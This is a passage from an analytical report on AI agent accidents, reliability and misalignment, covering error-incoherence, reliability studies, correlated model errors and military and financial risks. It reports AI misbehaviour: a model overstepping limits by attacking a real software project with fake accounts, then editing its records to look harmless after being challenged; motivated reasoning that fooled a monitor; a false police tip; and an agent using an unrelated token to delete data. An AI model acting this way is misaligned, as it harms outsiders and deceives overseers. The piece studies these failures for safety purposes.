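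The two explanations call for different fixes. If the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation, better evidence about where they were would have stopped them. If they leaned towards any conclusion that let them continue, more evidence might have done little, and developers would have to change the training. Developers would also have to distrust what the models write. Anthropic tested monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning after the event. The software missed the worst break-in because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Cutting the exercises off from the internet, as their designers had intended, would have worked under either explanation.

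A wrong aim in this sense needn't be secret or grand. Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond completing the exercise. But nobody asked them to complete it regardless of harm to strangers, and doing so counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definitions.

### Bias and variance

Since a model's account of itself is poor evidence, one alternative is to give it the same task many times and see whether it goes wrong in the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, built a measure on this idea using a standard result from statistics:

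error = bias² + variance.

Here the error is the average squared distance between the model's outputs and the right answer. The bias is the distance from the right answer to the model's average output. The variance is the average squared distance between the outputs and that average. Error-incoherence is the fraction of the error that comes from variance.

Suppose the right answer is 0. A steady model always outputs 1, so its bias is 1, its variance is 0 and its error is 1. An erratic model outputs +1 or −1 with equal probability. Its average output is 0, so it has no bias, but each output is 1 away from the average, so its variance is 1 and its error is also 1. Both models have the same error, but error-incoherence is 0 for the steady model and 1 for the erratic one.

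Averaging helps only the erratic model. Averaging four of its runs cuts its variance, and therefore its error, to 0.25, while the steady model's error stays at 1 regardless of the number of runs. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this pattern by averaging up to 32 answers from o4-mini, an OpenAI model. They note that averaging is seldom practical for agents, because people usually can't reset the world between attempts.

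For multiple-choice questions, the logarithmic penalty used in training replaces squared distances. If a model gives the right answer to a two-option question a probability of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.1 in the rest, its average penalty is 1.20. The runs average out to an even split, which has a penalty of 0.69. This is the bias, and the remaining 0.51 is variance. The error-incoherence is 0.51/1.20, or about 0.42.

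### Longer reasoning and larger models

The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The models answered science and general-knowledge questions, repaired software in SWE-bench, and answered questions about their own attitudes to safety. In most experiments, the researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the software repairs, they recorded which of the project's tests each attempt passed and compared that result with a full pass.

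Errors were more incoherent on questions that took longer reasoning. Difficulty could explain this, since models reason for longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length and compared the halves. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. Software repairs that took more actions showed the same pattern. Telling a model to reason for longer, however, improved accuracy and slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

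Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate at every level of difficulty. Their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

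Hägele and colleagues infer from their results that future systems doing long, complex work will sometimes cause "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour, and are less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results are the best experimental support for expecting accidents from very capable models. But a larger share of error coming from variance doesn't mean more accidents. If a model's squared bias falls from 0.4 to 0.1 and its variance from 0.2 to 0.1, its error-incoherence rises from a third to a half while its total error falls by two thirds.

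### Accidents that repeat and aims that seldom show

Consistent errors can be accidents too. A chart that gives the wrong height for a hill can cause one pilot after another to crash into it. Similarly, an agent that is connected to the production database, but has no way to tell this from its input, will delete live data in every run, so its error-incoherence is 0. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but this agent has exactly the objective its engineer gave it and is mistaken about which database it is connected to.

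A wrong aim, in turn, can look inconsistent. Score a run 1 if the agent does the harmful thing and 0 if it doesn't, and let p be the chance of harm. The average score is p, so the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to p, which makes the error-incoherence

p(1 − p) / p = 1 − p.

Any harm that occurs in 5% of runs therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.95, whether the agent occasionally slips or has a wrong aim that it rarely gets the chance to act on.

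Bias is also harder to measure in deployment, because calculating it requires knowing the right outcome, which a benchmark supplies but a company's file system usually doesn't. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks where they believe training rewarded roughly what people wanted. They worry that where it doesn't, greater capability would remove the variance and leave the wrong objective as the main source of error. Their results can't show that wrong aims are rare, because they tested models on tasks where such aims were least likely.

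### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through randomly selected web pages, making up an example task for each page and carrying it out. On one of them, the Philadelphia police's PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, it filled in a form to say it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who first learned of it from Anthropic on 7 October.

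Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days later, sorts the company's cases into four groups. In one, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have. Anthropic judged that the cases did minimal harm and were much less severe than the break-ins. It attributed most of them to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. That description doesn't obviously fit the Philadelphia tip, because a tip form is there for people to fill in and Claude's job was to carry out tasks on web pages.

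The tip may have been an accident, if Claude took the page for practice material and didn't realize that the form could reach people investigating a real death. But the site's address alone makes its subject clear. If Claude noticed that and sent the form anyway, it gave more weight to producing a finished example than to whether it was misleading the police.

Measuring error-incoherence can't show which of these readings is right. A single submission has no variance to measure, and even if Claude sent a false tip in each of a hundred repetitions, it might be missing the same fact each time. A better test would use a copy of the site with an added sentence saying that detectives read the tips. If Claude then stopped submitting false tips, it had probably lacked or overlooked that fact, but if it continued, ignorance would be a poor explanation. Anthropic said publicly that it was changing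 its training to make such behaviour less likely. Blocking Claude from submitting forms to live sites would have prevented this tip, whatever caused it.

### An attack on a real software project

Researchers have run a test of this kind on a more serious case. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well models could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the safeguards that normally block hacking were off. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models and found ten runs in which a model had acted against real people or organisations. Nine of these came from the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5.

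In the worst run, Mythos tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project. It created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who approves changes. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

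Mythos had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this belief explained the attack by restarting the session from just before the malicious submission. Mythos was working from a summary of its earlier progress, so the researchers could change what it was told by editing the summary. They made as many as 16 edits, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. A simulator answered the model's commands, so nothing reached the outside world.

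After about four of the edits, on average, Mythos answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Yet with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 runs out of 25. The explicit prohibition had a large effect where the facts had none, the reverse of what one would expect if Mythos had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional.

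Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that Mythos made, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos concluded that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but a human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file. Poor reasoning alone should also have produced some bad arguments that the maintainer was real. Mythos gave invalid arguments more often than less capable Claude models did. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that the motive was to complete the task.

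Error-incoherence gives erratic results on these runs. It is 0.79 in the original challenge, where Mythos acted against outsiders in 9 of 43 runs. It is 0 in the replays with 16 edits and 0.88 with the prohibition. Much of the variation in the original challenge may have come from how far each run got, because once Mythos was about to submit the code, it went ahead every time.

Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, offer a way to separate these effects. They write the rate of harmful actions as

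P(harm) = P(choice made) × P(harm | choice made),

where a model makes the choice if it either does the harm or refuses and accepts that its goal will fail. A harm rate of 10% could mean that a model always faces the choice and refuses nine times out of ten. It could equally mean that the model gets that far in one run out of ten and then always does the harm. In simulated office tasks with one open model, Qwen2.5-32B, low harm rates came mostly from runs that never reached a decision.

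AISI's wider test suggests that the same ambiguity affects stronger models. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated security challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read each model's written reasoning to see why it had stopped in the other runs.

| Model | Tried to deliver an attack | Main reason for stopping otherwise |
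|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 might have attacked if it had been easier.

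These results have weaknesses. The edited summary contradicted itself in places because it kept Mythos's old notes beside the new facts. It also included a prohibition, which people don't normally put in a progress summary. The replays were simulations, so a model that suspected this was right, even if its arguments were bad. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. All the tasks asked for hacking of some kind, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything.

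The low figures for newer Claude models are also uncertain because those models more often suspected that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of audit sessions with the newer Mythos 5.2, up from 32% with Opus 5. Test design also affects the results. In Anthropic's own simulations, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved harmfully about 30% of the time, far more often than in AISI's.

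### Adding the missing fact

A missing fact explains an error if the error goes away when somebody supplies the fact. An attack by Claude Opus 4.7 nearly meets this test. In one of the exercises that Anthropic investigated, Opus attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic replayed parts of the session with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus went ahead much less often. Not knowing this explains much of what it did, but not why it downloaded user data and deleted records without checking its assumption.

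Summer Yue's email assistant is a simpler case, because the instruction to wait for her approval had dropped out of its input. The PocketOS deletion remains ambiguous. The agent didn't know which environments used the volume, but it also took a token from an unrelated file to get past an obstacle. Only a replay could show whether it would still have deleted the volume if it had known that the volume held live data.

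A lack of understanding doesn't explain the attack by Mythos, because the relevant facts were in its input and it could state what followed from them when asked. Facts did have some effect on it: Mythos stood down when Anthropic replayed the separate break-in with unambiguous evidence that the internet was real. But a model that needs that much evidence before it stops has a different problem from an agent that was never told which database it had. The case supports Marcus's claim that models have no dependable grasp of rules, since 3 attacks in 25 runs is a poor record for obeying "DO NOT ATTACK", but it contradicts his diagnosis of a missing world model.

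Greater capability should also affect the two kinds of failure differently. An agent that deletes live data because it lacks a fact will do so less often as it gets better at finding things out. But in AISI's test, Mythos 5 attempted attacks far more often than the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and among OpenAI's models the rate rose with capability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because the more capable models could overcome practical obstacles that stopped the others.

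## How error rates, access and scale could turn an error into a catastrophe

Most of the agents that destroyed data in 2025 and 2026 could do so because somebody had given them more access than their task needed. Access was already central to Marcus's argument in 2023, when he wrote that "a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world" with only modest intelligence and access that the person should never have had.

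The example shows that the harm a mistake can do depends on access, regardless of the intelligence of whoever makes it. It assumes that someone has handed over the codes, and it doesn't show how likely the mistake is. To judge whether models have enough access to cause a catastrophe, we also need to know how often agents make harmful errors, whether many of them err at the same time, and what could prevent an error from leading to its worst result.

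### How reliable agents are

An average success rate is a poor measure of risk. Suppose two agents each complete 90% of their tasks. One always fails at the same kind of task, so its owner can give that work to someone else. The other fails unpredictably, so somebody has to check everything it does. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues therefore measured reliability separately from accuracy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), along four dimensions taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

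| Dimension | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Five runs of each task, compared by outcome, steps taken and cost |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with reworded instructions, failing tools or altered data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | The agent's own rating of its confidence, compared with whether it succeeded |
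| Safety | How often does it break constraints, and how badly? | A language model looks for violations and grades their severity |

An agent that succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task gets an outcome consistency score of (2p − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in 80% of runs, and 0.04 if it succeeds in 60%.

The safety score is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of a violation,

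where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall figure for reliability because averaging could hide a rare disaster. The score has a milder form of the same problem. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 4% of tasks and an agent that does grave harm in 1% both score 0.99. Since no violation can count for more than 1, losing every customer's records would weigh only four times as much as a trivial slip.

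The study was first released in February 2026, and the later version covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest from mid-2026. The models did 165 research and file-handling tasks from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Across models released over 24 months, accuracy rose a good deal, while overall reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools well, but many still did worse when an instruction was reworded. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

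Safety improved more than most of the other measures. Recent models broke constraints much less often, and serious violations were rare. The most common fault was a wrong charge or refund. This is evidence against the accident argument, but 26 tasks are too few to measure rare disasters. If an agent did no serious harm in 130 independent runs (five per task), its true rate of serious harm could still be just over 2%.

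Later results are mixed. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested how well OpenAI's Codex agent could rerun the code behind published research, using five models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, partly because an agent that succeeds nearly every time has little room to vary.

Predictability was much worse. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but reported an average confidence of 32%, and no agent's confidence separated its successes from its failures better than guessing would. A company that relied on such an agent to ask for help when unsure would get many needless questions and still miss errors. Neither study covers the GPT-6 or Claude 5 models, which may do better.

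### One chance in a thousand

High accuracy could eventually make these problems unimportant. In *New Paper*, a post about the reliability study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that agents working alone where the stakes are high need to be 99.9% to 99.999% accurate, and they doubt that agents are on course to reach that level. They acknowledge that agents would be perfectly reliable in three years if the trend continued in a straight line, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be about as hard as the one before.

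Even 99.9% isn't very safe for an agent that does a lot. If each action has a probability p of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful error in n actions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful error is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 99.999% accuracy, the chance over 1,000 actions falls to 1%, but over a million actions a harmful error is practically certain. Tang and colleagues found that some coding sessions caused hard-to-reverse damage, a moderate harm. At the rate they found, a company that ran 1,000 similar sessions would have about a 41% chance of at least one such episode.

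However, a harmful error becomes a catastrophe only if it threatens something irreplaceable and safeguards fail to stop it. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, one harmful action in a hundred threatens something irreplaceable, and safeguards stop 99% of those threats. The chance of catastrophe per action is then 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten million. An agent would have to take ten million actions, rather than a thousand, to reach the same 63% chance.

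Engineers make dangerous systems tolerably safe by ensuring that an accident requires several unlikely failures, so the small probabilities multiply, as they do here. Accidents can still become likely if the system is used an enormous number of times, which is possible with software that anyone can copy. The calculation also underestimates the risk if the layers of protection fail together, as PocketOS's database and backups did.

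It is also unsafe to estimate the worst case from ordinary failures. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are benign and a few are catastrophic. It also recommends measuring recoverability for agents that change things outside themselves. Recoverability mattered in Jason Lemkin's accident, where a working rollback prevented a permanent loss.

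### Errors that happen everywhere at once

The 63% figure also depends on errors being independent, like separate rolls of a die. Thousands of companies use the same few models, so their errors may not be independent.

If 1,000 agents each have a 0.1% chance of making a particular harmful error on any given day, and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one agent makes the error that day, but only about one chance in nine million that ten or more do. If the agents instead share a flaw and always fail together, none of them fails on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 fail on the remaining day. Both cases average one error a day, but correlation makes bad days rarer and far worse, because recovering a thousand companies' databases on the same morning is harder than recovering one.

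Bengio and colleagues warn that a small number of models underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can reach every application built on it. Using models from different companies may offer limited protection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, although some of the answers had probably leaked into the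 models' training data.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) objects that such figures depend on what one counts as independent. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will often agree, even if neither influences the other and they share no flaw. This is a fair criticism of claims about why models agree, but the reason matters less for accident risk. If every model on the market fails in a confusing situation, a company gains no protection by buying from two suppliers.

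*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports an experiment on how much protection multiple programs provide when some fail on the same inputs. AI coding agents, using 23 different models and three programming languages, wrote programs to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from a specification that human programmers had used in a famous 1986 experiment. The researchers ran the 48 programs that passed a preliminary test on the same million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

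Majority voting still cut failures by two thirds, from an average of 387 inputs for one program to 131 for three programs that voted. If the programs had failed independently, the trios would have failed less than once in a million inputs. Diversity therefore helps, but multiplying the programs' failure rates as if they were independent badly overestimates how much. The human programmers of 1986 also made overlapping mistakes, so the problem isn't unique to language models. But hiring a second human team is expensive, whereas people may be tempted to treat a second AI model as a cheap independent check.

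The overlap has limits. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which considers how insurers could cover agents, raises the risk of an outage or misconfiguration that disables many agents at once. But it notes that a single provider maintains several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of why small errors sometimes grow into disasters. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that a system with complex interactions and tight coupling will sooner or later have an accident in which several small failures combine, even if the people running it are competent. Interactions are complex if parts affect one another in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. Coupling is tight if one step follows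 another so quickly, or with so little slack, that nobody can intervene. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built. Extra safety devices may not prevent them, since each device adds interactions of its own.

The PocketOS accident fits this description on a small scale. The token's unexpected power over the database was a complex interaction, and the immediate deletion was tight coupling. Railway later loosened the coupling by adding a 48-hour delay, so if an agent made the same mistake today, the company would have time to undo it.

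Perrow's theory gives no timescale for accidents, so a long period without one can't refute it. Researchers at Berkeley pointed to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and fast but have very few accidents because their staff train constantly and report small errors. Perrow and the Berkeley researchers would probably agree that putting an unpredictable component into a fast system is risky if nobody has time to catch its mistakes.

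### Targets and crises

Speed has increased most visibly in military planning. In its 2026 war with Iran, the United States used the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence data and helps to choose targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. That is more than one target every 90 seconds. If an analyst needed an hour to check the information on each target, checking 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts an eight-hour shift.

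On 28 February, the first day of the war, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites reporting that an American investigation held the United States responsible. According to preliminary findings summarised in *AI in Iran* (Forecast International, 2026), the intelligence that led to the strike still showed the school as part of a neighbouring military base, to which the building had once belonged. A fence had separated the school from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, so part of the targeting data was about ten years old.

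In this case, an out-of-date fact reached a system with lethal access. That isn't evidence that AI caused the deaths, because analysts working from the same old records could have chosen the same building. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also says it is unclear exactly how the military used Maven. Maven is much larger than any language model inside it, and Forecast International thinks one published description of Claude's role was inaccurate. The more general concern is that a faster process leaves less time to notice an old record. Critics made this point about AI targeting at a September hearing in Washington, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026).

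In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides chose an action at the same time, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the crises, both sides made nuclear threats or preparations. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Occasionally the program replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was unintended. Three times a player reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases were accidents that happened to GPT-5.2. In one of these the model had chosen a final nuclear warning and in the other an expanded nuclear campaign, so the accident had only a short way to push it. The same accident during a diplomatic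 protest would have done far less. GPT-5.2 also became much more aggressive in games with a deadline, where its typical peak rose from nuclear posturing to beyond the threat of a strategic strike. (The games with deadlines also had different plots, so the deadline may not explain all of this.)

Payne's program caused the accidents, not any failure of understanding by the models, and the games can't show how often a real error would occur. But the games do suggest that a model in such a role would use up the safety margin that makes accidents survivable.

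A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Most of these were threats. The model that recommended nuclear use most often did so in 1.9% of answers. Models gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a recommendation that depends on the order of the options is not much better than a random one.

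None of this gives a model access to nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use them. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but he added that militaries already use such models to advise strategists. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* likewise predicts that the main effect will be on how people think about escalation and risk. A model that can't launch anything may still shape the options a leader sees, and the medical experiments give little reason to expect people to filter out its mistakes.

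### Traders who read the same news

Finance has both of Perrow's properties, because trades affect one another in ways that are hard to see and prices move in seconds. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that agents become a problem for the whole financial system, and not just for the firms that use them, when many are built on the same model.

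Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, express the difference in a formula. They split each agent's trade into a part that pushes the price towards an asset's true value and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then the variance of the average over N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as more agents join, because their independent quirks cancel out, but the second doesn't depend on the number of agents. In a test of seven models on 64 market scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so about half of the variance would remain even with an unlimited number of agents. Pairs of more capable models were more strongly correlated, though seven models are a small sample for inferring a trend.

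Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later dropped to 90. Replacing random traders with language models brought the price closer to the true value, because the models read the situation correctly and traded on it. The researchers then added eight comments to every trader's input each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high. When every trader was a language model, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. Only 42% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's orders pushed the price in the right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

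The set-up was harsh because the comments told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, every agent saw them, and no better-informed traders were present to profit from the mistake. A real exchange can also halt trading when prices fall too fast. The experiment therefore shows what happens if everyone acts on the same false report, but gives little evidence of how often that would occur. Planting such comments on purpose would be misuse, but a faulty data feed could have the same effect by accident.

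### The case for ordinary engineering

No documented accident of this kind comes close to a catastrophe. In the best-documented cases, people lost data, money or time, and the owners of the lost databases mostly recovered them. This record is somewhat reassuring, but less than it seems, because even if the chance of a disaster were 5% a year, there would be an 86% chance of three years passing without one.

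Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that harm from narrow AI systems stays limited in scope, even when it is dire. Its view of what AI can do is out of date, and the same model now serves hospitals, banks and programmers. But what a system can reach still limits the scope of the harm it can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the reliability study, made the fullest case for this kind of optimism in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They see AI as a tool that people can control, like earlier general-purpose technologies, and expect it to spread slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous. Developers and users can apply methods familiar from other industries, such as fail-safes, monitoring and giving a program only the permissions it needs. This view is consistent with the finding that agents are unreliable, because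 a power company has good reason not to connect an untrustworthy agent to a power station.

Aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aircraft can meet that target without any single component being that reliable, because they have duplicate systems and their crews practise for failures. By comparison, an agent that acts once a minute and avoids harm 99.999% of the time would still make a harmful error about every 1,700 hours.

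The disagreement with Marcus is largely about whether people will apply these methods before they grant access. For ordinary databases they often haven't, partly because the person who grants access may not bear the whole loss. For example, PocketOS chose its agent and its hosting company, but the car rental firms that depended on it did not. In fields such as aviation, regulators can forbid an unsafe connection. Nobody has shown that power companies or nuclear forces are handing over control of their systems as casually as start-ups grant access to theirs.

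Human approval is the most widely recommended safeguard for acts that can't be undone. It works best when such acts are rare and the person has time and independent information. If five of an agent's 1,000 actions are irreversible, a person can examine those five properly, but someone who must approve all 1,000 will soon approve them without reading. Even careful reading fails if the person shares the agent's false belief, as Alexey Grigorev shared Claude's. A delay or a separate backup would have protected him even though both were wrong.

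In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This doesn't settle how likely a catastrophic accident is, because the judgement concerns misalignment. Limited capability protects against a misaligned system, which may need great skill to get past the people trying to stop it. It protects much less against an agent that already has access and makes a mistake, since PocketOS's agent did its damage with one command.
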